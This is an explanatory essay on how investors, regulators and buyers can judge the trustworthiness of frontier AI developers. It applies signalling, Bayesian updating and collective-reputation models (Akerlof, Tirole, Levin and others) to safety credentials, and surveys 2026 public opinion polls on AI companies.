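# Distinguishing trustworthy AI developers when individual safety credentials cannot be told apart

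## What outsiders can and cannot see about an AI developer

Frontier developers like Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Investors, regulators and businesses that build on these models depend on work they do not see, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft and holding back a release when the tests go badly. These outsiders see the developer's credentials instead, meaning anything it shows as evidence of its trustworthiness, such as a safety policy, a test result, a certificate or an outside assessor's report.

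Competing firms hold much the same credentials. Suppose a hospital group wants a model to summarise patient records and has Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on its shortlist. All four publish test results and have a published policy on how they will test for and limit severe risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a policy. The four shortlisted companies have also had the same outside review, a pilot in which METR examined the risks from AI agents that each company used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the pilot.

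A regulator deciding which AI company to inspect first has little information to tell them apart, and will soon have another credential that does not help. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. It follows from the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments that the six companies signed in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

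### Trust, trustworthiness and the company behind the model

Trust is an attitude. Trustworthiness is a property of whoever receives the trust, and the two can come apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives two conditions on which most accounts agree: a trustworthy party is competent to do what others trust it to do, and willing to do it. Trust is usually specific as well. The hospital may trust a developer to keep records confidential without trusting it to cancel a profitable release. And trust can be justified, in that it rests on good evidence, while the party in question is in fact untrustworthy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill therefore rejects the common goal of "more trust". "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," says O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*

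Philosophers disagree about what the willingness has to consist of. Some accept any motive, including self-interest, as long as good behaviour is likely enough. Others require goodwill or a moral commitment, since otherwise trust would be no different from relying on an alarm clock. Outsiders to a company do not need to settle this dispute. They can define a trustworthy developer as a firm that would keep its safety commitments even when breaking them would benefit the firm and nobody would be likely to notice, whether because of conscience or, perhaps, because its board plans for the long term. This definition excludes firms that behave well only when observed. Such firms are hard to distinguish from trustworthy ones because the two act differently in the situations that outsiders see least.

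The safety of a model is a separate matter from the trustworthiness of its developer. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) observes that trust in technology rests mainly on competence and reliability, whereas trust in people and institutions also rests on motives and integrity. The paper proposes several ways for developers to earn trust, including audits, rewards for finding flaws, and sharing incident reports, but it treats motives as mostly outside the scope of these tools.

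A good test score is evidence about one model at one time. The company decides what replaces that model, whether the safeguards stay on, and what happens after a bad result. It can also reorganise the people who make those decisions. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta disbanded its Responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its Ethics & Society division and OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety functions. Outsiders may see little of these changes, which would not alter the score of a model already on sale.

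### Why buyers do not find out afterwards

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. A buyer can judge a shirt before paying for it and a restaurant meal after eating it. Some goods, called credence goods, are hard to judge even after use. For example, a car owner who pays for a new gearbox may never learn whether the old one needed replacing. The safety of an AI developer has the features of a credence good to an unusual degree.

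Serious failures are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a careless developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophic failure each year and a careful developer runs a 0.1% risk. The careless developer has a 95.1% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, compared with 99.5% for the careful one.

Some of the riskiest use also happens before customers have any product to judge. Companies run their own models internally to write code, generate training data and help build the next model. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (*Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), Kwon and Casper point out that a model in internal use generates none of the user reports, independent research or press coverage that a public release attracts. Yet companies often run internal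 versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models built to comply with any request. Regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist or how staff use them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

The law has only partly closed the gap. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, and Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism for verifying them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that neither SB 53 nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models specifies what developers should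 disclose about internal use. The paper's own list of questions suggests what outsiders do not routinely learn, such as how long internal agents run without a human steering them, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tested its model's ability to consistently fool the systems that monitor it.

A model can also harm people who did not buy it. According to METR, the dangers that safety policies most often cover include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power company, the company and its customers bear the loss, while a hospital that uses the same model to summarise records notices no change in the service it pays for. The hospital's satisfaction is therefore no evidence of whether the model helps attackers, and the hospital has little commercial reason to find out.

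Investors have money at stake, but few say they can assess AI risks well. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a small 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are more likely to succeed financially. Only 27% felt they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compare the outcome to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers who cannot see quality discount every seller's claims alike.

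### The kinds of credential and who issues them

| Credential | Who issues it | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | The developer | How the company intends to act |
| Test results, often in a "system card" that accompanies a model | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | One model, usually before release |
| Signed public commitments | The developer, often at a government's invitation | How the company intends to act |
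| Risk summary filed with a regulator | The developer | Risks from internal use; buyers do not see it |
| Certificate, for example under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI | A certifier: a body that tests firms or products against a standard and issues a pass, grade or mark | The company's procedures, or a product |
| Grade on a public scorecard | A nonprofit or research group | Company practices, so far as reviewers can learn about them |
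| Assessor's report | An outside assessor: an organisation that examines a developer's models or conduct from a position of claimed independence | Whatever the developer gives the assessor access to |

The firm itself writes the first four and can often revise them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, so a buyer who relied on an earlier version would have to check which of its commitments remain in the latest. Frequent revision may mean that a firm is learning or that it is backing away from its commitments, and a buyer cannot tell which from the version number alone.

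Credentials from outside bodies have different limits. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments of AI governance, from laws to consumer labels, and rated only one, the Swiss-developed Digital Trust Label, as strong at giving the market a usable signal. They rated six, including ISO/IEC 42001, as giving none. They argue for a new certification scheme, which gives them a reason to rate existing ones poorly, but ISO/IEC 42001 was never designed to rank firms.

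METR reviewed four companies in depth. Its staff had access to the companies' most capable internal models, and the companies had no right to approve the public report. However, a company could leave the pilot silently partway through, and METR "made efforts not to invite salient comparisons between companies". All four can therefore cite the review, and readers learn a good deal about internal AI agents at the companies as a group but much less about which company handles them best.

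### How much a credential should change an estimate

Economists call the outcome pooling when trustworthy firms and others show the same credential, so outsiders learn nothing from it. They call it separation when only trustworthy firms find the credential worth acquiring, so outsiders can use it to identify them. The usual condition for separation, which comes from Michael Spence's work on signalling, is roughly that other firms would have to spend more money or effort on the credential than it is worth to them. Most real credentials fall between these two extremes, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, can be used to calculate how much a credential should change an outsider's estimate that a firm is trustworthy.

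Suppose that 40 of every 100 developers are trustworthy, and that 95% of the trustworthy developers and 90% of the rest hold a certain credential. That makes 38 trustworthy holders (95% of 40) and 54 others (90% of 60). An outsider who sees the credential can then estimate the chance that the developer is trustworthy at 38/92, or about 41%, which is roughly one percentage point higher than without it. If instead 80% of trustworthy developers and 20% of the others held the credential, there would be 32 trustworthy holders and 12 others, and the estimate would rise to 32/44, or about 73%.

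The likelihood ratio compresses this into one number. It is how many times likelier a trustworthy firm is than another firm to hold the credential:

$$\text{odds after seeing it} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{credential} \mid \text{trustworthy})}{P(\text{credential} \mid \text{other})}$$

A credential is informative when trustworthy firms hold it much more often than other firms do. Suppose the odds that a firm is trustworthy are 40 to 60 before we see its credential. Seeing the credential multiplies those odds by the share of trustworthy firms that hold it divided by the share of other firms that do. A ratio of 0.95/0.90, about 1.06, barely changes the odds, while a ratio of 0.80/0.20, which is 4, changes them substantially. In pooling, both kinds of firm hold the credential equally often, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the odds stay the same. In separation, only trustworthy firms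 hold it, so the denominator is zero and the estimated probability that a holder is trustworthy rises to 100%.

| Trustworthy firms holding it | Other firms holding it | Likelihood ratio | Estimate if the firm has it | Estimate if the firm lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 41% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 4 | 73% | 14% |
| 100% | 100% | 1 | 40% | no such firm |

A credential's usefulness thus depends on which firms lack it. A larger share of trustworthy firms hold the credential in the first row than the one in the second, but the second is far more useful because most of the other firms lack it. As the last column shows, lacking a near-universal credential lowers the estimate substantially, from 40% to 25%, but only 8 firms in 100 lack one. A buyer can use such a credential to rule out a few firms and then has to choose among the rest by other means.

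Weak credentials add up slowly. It would take about 26 of them, each with a ratio of 1.06, to equal a single credential with a ratio of 4, and only if they were independent within each group of firms. They rarely would be, because a company with the staff to produce a polished policy can usually produce a polished system card too. The five clean years in the earlier example are also weak evidence. Their ratio is 99.5/95.1, or about 1.05, which again leaves the estimate at 41%.

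The ratio also depends on which firms are being compared. Twenty companies have joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments and developers agreed in Seoul in 2024 and which call for a published safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six signatories that had yet to publish one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. A framework could therefore help an outsider choose between OpenAI and Zhipu, although size or home country might explain the difference just as well as trustworthiness. It does not help the hospital, because all four of its candidates have one. SB 53 makes frameworks less useful for telling developers apart, since it requires every large frontier developer it covers to publish one.

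### Whether the firms are really indistinguishable

Outsiders can tell some AI developers apart more easily than others. Published safety policies do differ. All twelve that METR compared include safeguards on deployment, but only eight state conditions for halting the development of a model. Those of Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI do not. By July 2026, however, expert reviewers judged that four of the eight firms with such conditions, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). A buyer could not have relied on the halting clause to identify firms that would keep it.

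The same reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's scorecard, and found large differences. Anthropic came first with 2.66 points, a C+, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI failed despite having a published safety policy. It is also the AI business behind SpaceX's signature on the White House accord, so by January both Anthropic and xAI should be able to say that they have an external auditor. Having an auditor will therefore not distinguish them, though the auditors' findings may.

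Grades of this kind measure what reviewers can learn about a company's practices, not how it would act if keeping a commitment went against its interests and nobody was looking. They are still reasonable grounds for thinking that outsiders can tell the best-documented developers from the worst. There is less evidence to separate the leaders, since three companies scored within two-thirds of a point of one another, have similar policies, and have all softened them. An outsider choosing among those three ends up close to their starting estimate, 40% in the example, which is a belief about frontier developers as a group.

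## How a group's past shapes the trust given to each member

The starting estimate of 40% in the examples above was an assumption. Real buyers, investors and regulators who cannot tell firms apart have to base their estimates mostly on how firms of that kind have behaved before. A collective reputation is what outsiders expect of a firm because of its group's past conduct. It also helps determine how much each firm gains by being careful.

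### Paying for the average

The used-car market is the standard example of buyers judging a product by its group. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, assumes that the seller of a used car knows whether it is good and the buyer does not. Good and bad cars therefore sell at the same price, which depends on their average quality. That price is too low for the owners of the best cars, who keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars drop out too. This is a case of adverse selection, the tendency of an offer or scheme to attract the participants its creator least wants.

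The process can destroy a market. In Akerlof's numerical example, nobody buys a car at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. The quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. At any price p up to 2, only owners who value their cars below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2, which a buyer values at three quarters of p. Above 2, every owner would sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer.

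The comparison with used cars only partly fits AI developers. Buyers cannot see how careful a developer is, much as they cannot see the state of a car's gearbox. But a car's quality is already settled when its owner decides whether to sell, whereas a developer decides every year how much to spend on safety. When buyers will not pay extra for care, a developer that has paid for data centres and hired researchers still has strong reasons to stay in the market, and it can cut its safety spending instead of leaving.

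Akerlof argues in the paper's introduction that when buyers judge by a statistic for the whole market, the returns to good quality "accrue mainly to the entire group", so each seller has an incentive to offer something worse. Suppose four developers look alike to buyers, and one of them spends $50 million a year on better safeguards. Over time, buyers notice that the industry's record has improved, and they pay $100 million a year more for AI products. If the four firms share that equally, the careful firm gets back only $25 million of its $50 million, although the group comes out ahead.

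The AI market is unlikely to disappear as the market in Akerlof's model does, because buyers also pay for what a model can do, and they can judge much of that themselves. But developers have a motive to spend less on the qualities buyers cannot judge, including safety. The motive to cut is stronger where the harms fall on third parties, such as the victims of a cyberattack, because many buyers would not pay to prevent those harms even if they could tell which models were safer. This does not establish that any developer has cut safety spending.

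Real buyers may also be worse at judging the average than Akerlof assumes. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, about possible skin cancers, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, participants could use their own judgement or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, and three, six or nine of the ten were bad. When participants had no information about individual systems, delegating was worthwhile only if three were bad. Participants delegated too little in that case and too much when most systems were bad, and they learned only slightly from experience.

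Erlei and colleagues fixed both the price and the set of sellers, so the experiment could not test whether good sellers leave or cut quality. It does suggest that beliefs about a group of AI products can be wrong in either direction and slow to correct. Unlike buyers of safety, participants learned after every decision whether it had been right.

Akerlof's remedies include guarantees, licences and brand names. A brand name helps because disappointed customers can stop buying. But customers must first find out that they have reason to be disappointed, and with AI safety they often won't.

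### Tirole's model of trust

Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993) analyzes what happens when outsiders learn of some of a group member's past misconduct but not all of it. Collective reputation matters in this middle case. If outsiders never learned what an individual member had done, no member would gain by protecting the group's name, and if they always learned it, they would have no use for the group's reputation.

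Tirole applies his model mainly to corruption, but it is general. In each period, every member of the group meets a new outsider, who offers one of two tasks. The trusting task is worth more to the outsider if the member behaves honestly, and the guarded task limits the damage if the member cheats. A hospital might let an AI model update patient records unsupervised (trusting) or have a clerk check every change (guarded). A regulator might accept a developer's own test results or send inspectors. For a developer, cheating could mean skipping a promised safety test to release a model sooner.

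The outsider's payoffs, with numbers chosen for illustration, are:

| | Member behaves honestly | Member cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting task | H = 10 | D = −8 |
| Guarded task | h = 5 | d = 2 |

The model requires only that H > h > d > D and that d is positive, so the outsider always prefers the guarded task to no deal.

The group has three types of member. Honest members, who correspond to trustworthy developers, never cheat. Dishonest members always cheat. Opportunists do whatever pays, taking into account what cheating may do to their reputation. Outsiders know how common each type is, but their only evidence about a particular member's type is an imperfect track record. If a member has ever cheated, each new outsider has some chance of finding out. An outsider who doesn't find out sees the same clean record as for a member who has never cheated.

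Let p be the probability that the member will behave honestly this time. The trusting task is the better choice if its expected value is at least as high as that of the guarded task:

$$pH + (1-p)D \ \ge\ ph + (1-p)d$$

Collecting the terms in p and 1 − p gives a threshold for trust:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \ \ge\ \frac{d-D}{H-h}$$

The left side is the odds of honest conduct. On the right, d − D is how much caution gains if the member cheats, and H − h is how much it loses if the member is honest. In the illustration the ratio is 10/5, so the odds must be at least 2 to 1, a probability of two thirds. The threshold rises with the harm from misplaced trust. If D were −98 instead of −8, the odds would have to be at least 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

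Whether a clean record meets the threshold depends on how the opportunists behave. Suppose that 30% of members are honest, 20% are dishonest and 50% are opportunists, and that outsiders notice past cheating half the time. This example leaves out new entrants, who have had no chance to cheat. If the opportunists behave well, then out of every 100 members, 90 have clean records, of whom 80 behave honestly and 10 have cheated unnoticed. If the opportunists cheat, 65 have clean records, of whom only 30 behave honestly and 35 have cheated unnoticed.

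| | Opportunists behave well | Opportunists cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Honest conduct, given a clean record | 80/90, or 89% | 30/65, or 46% |
| Expected value of the trusting task | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| Expected value of the guarded task | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Outsider's choice | Trusting | Guarded |

(Counting new entrants makes little difference. If a tenth of members leave each period and newcomers replace them, the probabilities are 88% and 44%.)

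A clean record is equally strong evidence in both columns. Honest members always have one and cheats have one only half the time, so its likelihood ratio is 2. The starting odds differ, at 80 to 20 in the first column and 30 to 70 in the second. An honest firm in the second column can therefore have the same record as it would in a better group and still get the guarded task. For its clean record to earn trust, outsiders would have to notice about 79% of past cheating instead of 50%.

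The illustration also suggests that some decisions are too risky to base on a clean record. At the 95% threshold, outsiders would choose the guarded task even in the first column, where every opportunist behaves well.

### Why the same group can settle into either state

Opportunists decide which column the group ends up in. Suppose an opportunist earns B from the trusting task and a smaller amount b from the guarded one, and gains an extra G whenever it cheats. Let x be the chance that a new outsider finds out about past cheating. Let δ be the weight the opportunist gives to next period's earnings relative to this period's. δ is below 1, partly because the firm may not survive until the next period.

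Consider an opportunist that has never cheated, in a group that outsiders trust. If x stays the same however often it has cheated, then after cheating once it may as well carry on. Cheating brings in G every period from now on. From the next period, it also costs the opportunist B − b whenever an outsider finds out, which averages x(B − b) per period. Since this loss starts one period later than the gain, it counts for a little less, and the opportunist behaves well if

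$$\delta x (B-b) \ \ge\ G$$

For example, if δ is 0.8, x is 0.5 and B − b is 4, the left side is 1.6. An opportunist that could gain 1.5 by cheating would behave well, because 1.6 is slightly more than 1.5.

If outsiders instead expect opportunists to cheat, they offer everyone the guarded task, even members with clean records. A clean record then earns nothing, so an opportunist cheats for any gain, which confirms the outsiders' expectation. Both states can therefore be stable for the same firms with the same payoffs. No outsider or opportunist can easily leave the bad state on their own. In the illustration, an outsider who offers the trusting task gives up 3.4 for an expected 0.3, and an opportunist that behaves well gives up 1.5 for nothing.

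The condition helps show where AI developers are most tempted to cheat. For models used only inside a company, x is probably low because there are no outside users to report problems. If x were 0.2 in the example, the left side would fall to 0.64 and opportunists would cheat even in a trusted group. B − b is small if customers treat careful and careless firms alike. G is large if releasing a model a month early wins the market, and δ is small for a firm that expects the next two years to be decisive. A regulator could use penalties to reduce the gain from cheating.

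### Why one bad episode can last

Tirole also asks what happens to a trusted group after a single bad period. Suppose cheating becomes so profitable for one period, date 0, that every opportunist does it. In AI, a race to release the first model of a new kind might have this effect. At date 1, the gain from cheating returns to its old level of 1.5, at which opportunists used to behave well.

Members who cheated at date 0 now have a record that outsiders may discover. In this version of the model, they cannot repair that record, and further cheating does not make discovery more likely, so they keep cheating. This explains why the trouble lasts for a while, but not yet why it would outlast the members responsible.

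A group's past can lower trust in newcomers, who have done nothing wrong, because outsiders cannot distinguish them from old members whose cheating has escaped notice. Suppose again that newcomers replace a tenth of the group each period. Even if every opportunist among the newcomers behaved well, a clean record at date 1 would imply only a 51% chance of honest conduct. That chance would not exceed two thirds until date 6.

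An opportunist arriving at date 1 thus has to wait at least five periods to benefit from a clean record, while the gain from cheating is immediate. It now behaves well only if δ⁵x(B − b) ≥ G. With the numbers above, the left side is about 0.66 and the right side is 1.5, so the newcomer cheats. The group then contains as many members with a bad past as before, so opportunists who arrive at date 2 face the same wait and also cheat. Every later generation does the same, and the group remains distrusted long after the original offenders have gone.

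A short crackdown may not help. Suppose tough enforcement makes cheating unprofitable only during date 1. Opportunists who arrive in that period behave well, but when enforcement ends, trust is still at least four periods away. The left side of the condition has risen only to about 0.82, so they start cheating. In this example, enforcement would have to last four periods. Trust would then be one period away and the left side would be back at 1.6, so opportunists could find it worthwhile to behave well after enforcement ends, provided they expected one another to do so.

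A single bad period was enough to cause the damage. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general result. It depends on newcomers replacing old members slowly, the gain from cheating being fairly large, and evidence of past misconduct never fading.

These conditions fit AI developers to varying degrees. The group is small and its members seldom disappear, which in the model makes suspicion last longer. Outsiders know when each company was founded, so they would not mistake a new developer for an old one. But Tirole uses a member's unknown age to represent outsiders' more general uncertainty about how many opportunities to cheat a member has had. That fits AI well, since outsiders rarely know how often a company has had to choose between running a safety test and meeting a release date. A new developer would still inherit suspicion if buyers thought it had already faced several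 such choices in private.

The analogy is weaker in two other ways. Tirole's members keep their type for life, but companies can change their leaders, so an opportunist may become trustworthy or the reverse. Tirole's members are also too small to affect the group's reputation on their own, whereas one of four leading AI developers can affect it a good deal and so has at least some reason to protect it.

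### When conditions change gradually

In Tirole's model, conditions stay the same apart from one shock. In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) lets the cost of good behaviour drift at random. The group members in Levin's model are workers whose individual records can improve or worsen after each job, so a bad record need not be permanent.

The value of a good record depends on what others are doing. Levin gives the example of a doctor sued for malpractice. The lawsuit severely damages the doctor's reputation if other patients believe that only the least attentive doctors are sued, but does little damage if they believe that lawsuits are common and that they can learn little about a doctor from one. In the second case, the doctor also has little incentive to avoid being sued. The same may apply to safety pledges, now that several developers have weakened theirs. The more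 buyers expect every developer to do this, the less the next one would lose by doing it.

When the cost of good work is constant, Levin finds up to three steady outcomes in which members do not randomise. In one, everyone capable of good work does it, and in another, nobody does. In the third, members with good records work to keep them, while members with bad records do not try to recover. If the third outcome applied to AI, a few developers might keep protecting their good reputations while the others saw no reason to improve.

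Once the cost drifts, and under some further assumptions, the model has only one equilibrium. Members behave well if the cost is below a certain level, and that level is higher for a group with a better reputation. For example, a well-regarded group might behave well until the cost exceeds 8, while a poorly regarded group might not start until the cost falls below 3. A well-regarded group that begins at a cost of 5 therefore behaves well. Fierce competition then raises the cost to 9 for long enough to ruin the group's reputation. When the cost returns to 5, the group continues to behave badly because the cost would now have to fall below 3.

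This makes a good collective reputation worth protecting before it is damaged. It also means that modest help, such as making safety testing slightly cheaper, may do nothing for a group that outsiders already distrust, while a larger change could begin to restore trust.

### When a shared reputation helps

Other economists have found that sharing a reputation can make firms invest more in quality, partly because it gives buyers more evidence. Fishman, Finkelstein and colleagues (2011), in *The Economics of Collective Brands*, consider small producers, such as winegrowers, whose individual records are too short to be worth building. Buyers can learn more from the record of a whole region, so a member may invest when it would not have done so alone, provided that investment makes a large difference to quality. A group that cannot monitor its members and expel those that do not invest must also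 not be too large, or each member will leave the effort to the rest.

Fishman and colleagues cite an experiment by Huck and Lünser that fits this account. More sellers invested in quality when buyers knew the average record of all sellers than when buyers knew only the record of the seller they were dealing with. Average quality fell as the number of sellers rose.

Frontier developers are few enough, but the requirement that investment make a large difference is a problem. In the model, investing raises a firm's chance of a good outcome from b to g, and a good outcome raises the price buyers will pay by at most g − b. Without monitoring, the firm's expected reward for investing is therefore at most (g − b)², while the benefit to buyers is g − b. In the earlier example, a careful developer has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe in a year and a careless one has 99%. The difference is 0.009,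 so the reward for being careful is at most 0.9% of its value to buyers.

Pooling developers' records adds little evidence about how careful they are to prevent rare failures. Twenty clean years, five from each of four developers, are only about 1.2 times as likely if all four are careful as if all four are careless. A shared reputation might be more informative about failures that happen often enough to be counted, such as privacy breaches or unreliable answers.

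Sharing a reputation can also prevent complacency and despair. In *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016) observe that a firm with an excellent name may stop investing because it has little more to gain, and a firm with a terrible name may give up. In their model, two firms sell either under separate names or under one name. Customers remember the last two periods, but with a shared name they cannot tell which firm produced which result, so they are less likely to form an extreme opinion of either firm.

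They find that the shared name strengthens incentives in two situations:

- Competent firms that invest almost never fail, and the group starts with a low reputation. Clothing and other generic manufactured goods are their examples. A single failure would ruin an individual firm's name, but under a shared name the next success still counts for something.
- Only firms with special know-how that invest can succeed, and the group starts with a high reputation, as with Swiss watches. A single success would settle an individual firm's name, whereas under a shared name a failure still hurts.

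In both situations, firms must also not care too much about the future. In the know-how case, it is sufficient that a dollar in the next period is worth no more than about 33 cents today. This condition matters because a patient firm is more tempted to rely on its partner's later efforts to restore the shared name, not because impatience makes firms more careful in this model.

AI safety looks more like the first situation, since careful developers should almost never have a catastrophe. A low starting reputation such as 40% might then make sharing a name useful, and developers in a race may well be impatient. But either kind of name motivates a firm only if its record shows whether the firm has invested. If careless developers also avoid catastrophe 99% of the time, both kinds give firms very little incentive to invest, so it hardly matters which is better.

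The kind of news that reaches outsiders turns out to be decisive. Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024), in *Collective Quality*, study producers who differ in what it costs them to supply high quality. Experts discover a product's quality with probability e, and buyers judge all other products by the group's reputation, μ, which is the chance that such a product is good. A producer invests if its cost is below a certain limit, and the limit depends on what the experts reveal. With e set at 0.5, the limits are:

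| What experts reveal | Highest cost at which a producer invests | If μ = 0.8 | If μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only good quality | e(1 − μ) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Good and bad quality alike | e | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only bad quality | eμ | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If only good news becomes public, as with wine awards, a poor group reputation strengthens incentives, because a producer gains more by standing out from the group. Free riders then do some good by keeping the group's reputation low enough to motivate the others. Fleckinger and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a shared reputation does better than individual ones when experts discover very little. If only bad news becomes public, as in Tirole's model, a poor reputation removes the incentive, because a producer has little to lose from exposure when buyers already expect low quality.

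The bottom row seems to fit the trustworthiness of AI developers best. The public rarely hears when a developer keeps a commitment, but a broken one may leak out or cause an incident. Test results and assessors' reports could provide good news only if they distinguished the careful firms, and nearly all the leading developers have the same ones. A poor collective reputation is therefore more likely to weaken developers' incentives than to strengthen them, at least for now.

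Even where good news dominates, a beneficial group may break up. The producers who can supply quality at the lowest cost always earn more under their own names, so they leave unless the group compensates them. One way to keep them is to charge a membership fee that funds bonuses for members whose quality experts confirm.

Where bad news dominates, splitting the group can help. If the producers with costs up to e form their own group, there is an equilibrium in which all of them invest, because they have a shared good reputation to lose, and the rest do not. For AI, outsiders would have to recognise which firms belong in the better group and keep the others out.

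## How one firm's failure spreads, and what industry bodies do about it

Polls from 2026 suggest that most Americans judge AI companies as a group, as in models of collective reputation, largely because they know too little about any one company to judge it separately. People who know the companies better rank them quite differently.

### Do people judge AI developers as a group?

Distrust of AI companies as a class is widespread, and it began before the incidents of summer 2026. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public and 55% of AI experts had little or no confidence that companies would handle AI responsibly. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found the same public figure among 5,119 adults. When asked how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", 38% answered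 "not too much" and 21% "none".

Other pollsters asked about AI companies specifically. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) gives results from the polling firm Morning Consult. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) covers battleground congressional districts. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out after the summer's incidents.

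| Poll | When and who | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026, 5,119 US adults | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% little or none, 33% some or more |
| Laughlin | 6 May 2026, 1,048 US adults | Whether AI companies can be trusted to use AI responsibly | "Cannot" leads "can" by 14 points |
| Navigator Research | July 2026, battleground districts | View of AI companies | 65% unfavourable, 23% favourable |
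| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026, US adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% little or none, 24% some or a lot |

The 59% and 74% figures do not show that distrust rose over the year, because Pew asked about companies and Quinnipiac about their leaders, whom people may like less. Questions that pollsters repeated show no single trend. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026. After the summer's incidents, Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) puts favourable views of AI itself at 46% in early October, up from 42% in September.

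Some of this distrust has little to do with AI developers. In Laughlin's figures, respondents trusted themselves, their families and their friends to use AI responsibly, and on balance distrusted every other group listed. AI companies (−14) were distrusted less than large technology companies (−18), news organisations (−22) and the federal government (−28). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that only 27% trusted businesses in general to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

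The most direct test of whether people tell the companies apart is Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026). In March and April, 1,087 adults heard a list of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and recorded a spoken answer to the question "Do you have strong feelings, positive or negative, about any of these companies?" Most had little to say because they did not know enough about the companies to distinguish them. Low name recognition is part of the problem. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of the 1,690 respondents had heard of ChatGPT, but only 51% had heard of Claude.

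Laughlin also reports how far people trust individual brands "to do the right thing". The last column below leaves out everyone without an opinion.

| Brand (March and April 2026) | Trust a lot or some | Trust not much or not at all | No opinion | Trusting share of those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
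| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

Trust in these brands did not move together either. In the year to April, net trust rose by 6 points for Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic, and fell by 2.2 for OpenAI and 5.5 for xAI. The ten leading brands had an average net trust of 8.5 points in April, compared with −14 for "AI companies" in May. The questions differ, but people may also think of a useful product when they hear "Gemini" and of an industry they dislike when they hear "AI companies". If so, trust in a brand is weak evidence of how careful people think its developer is.

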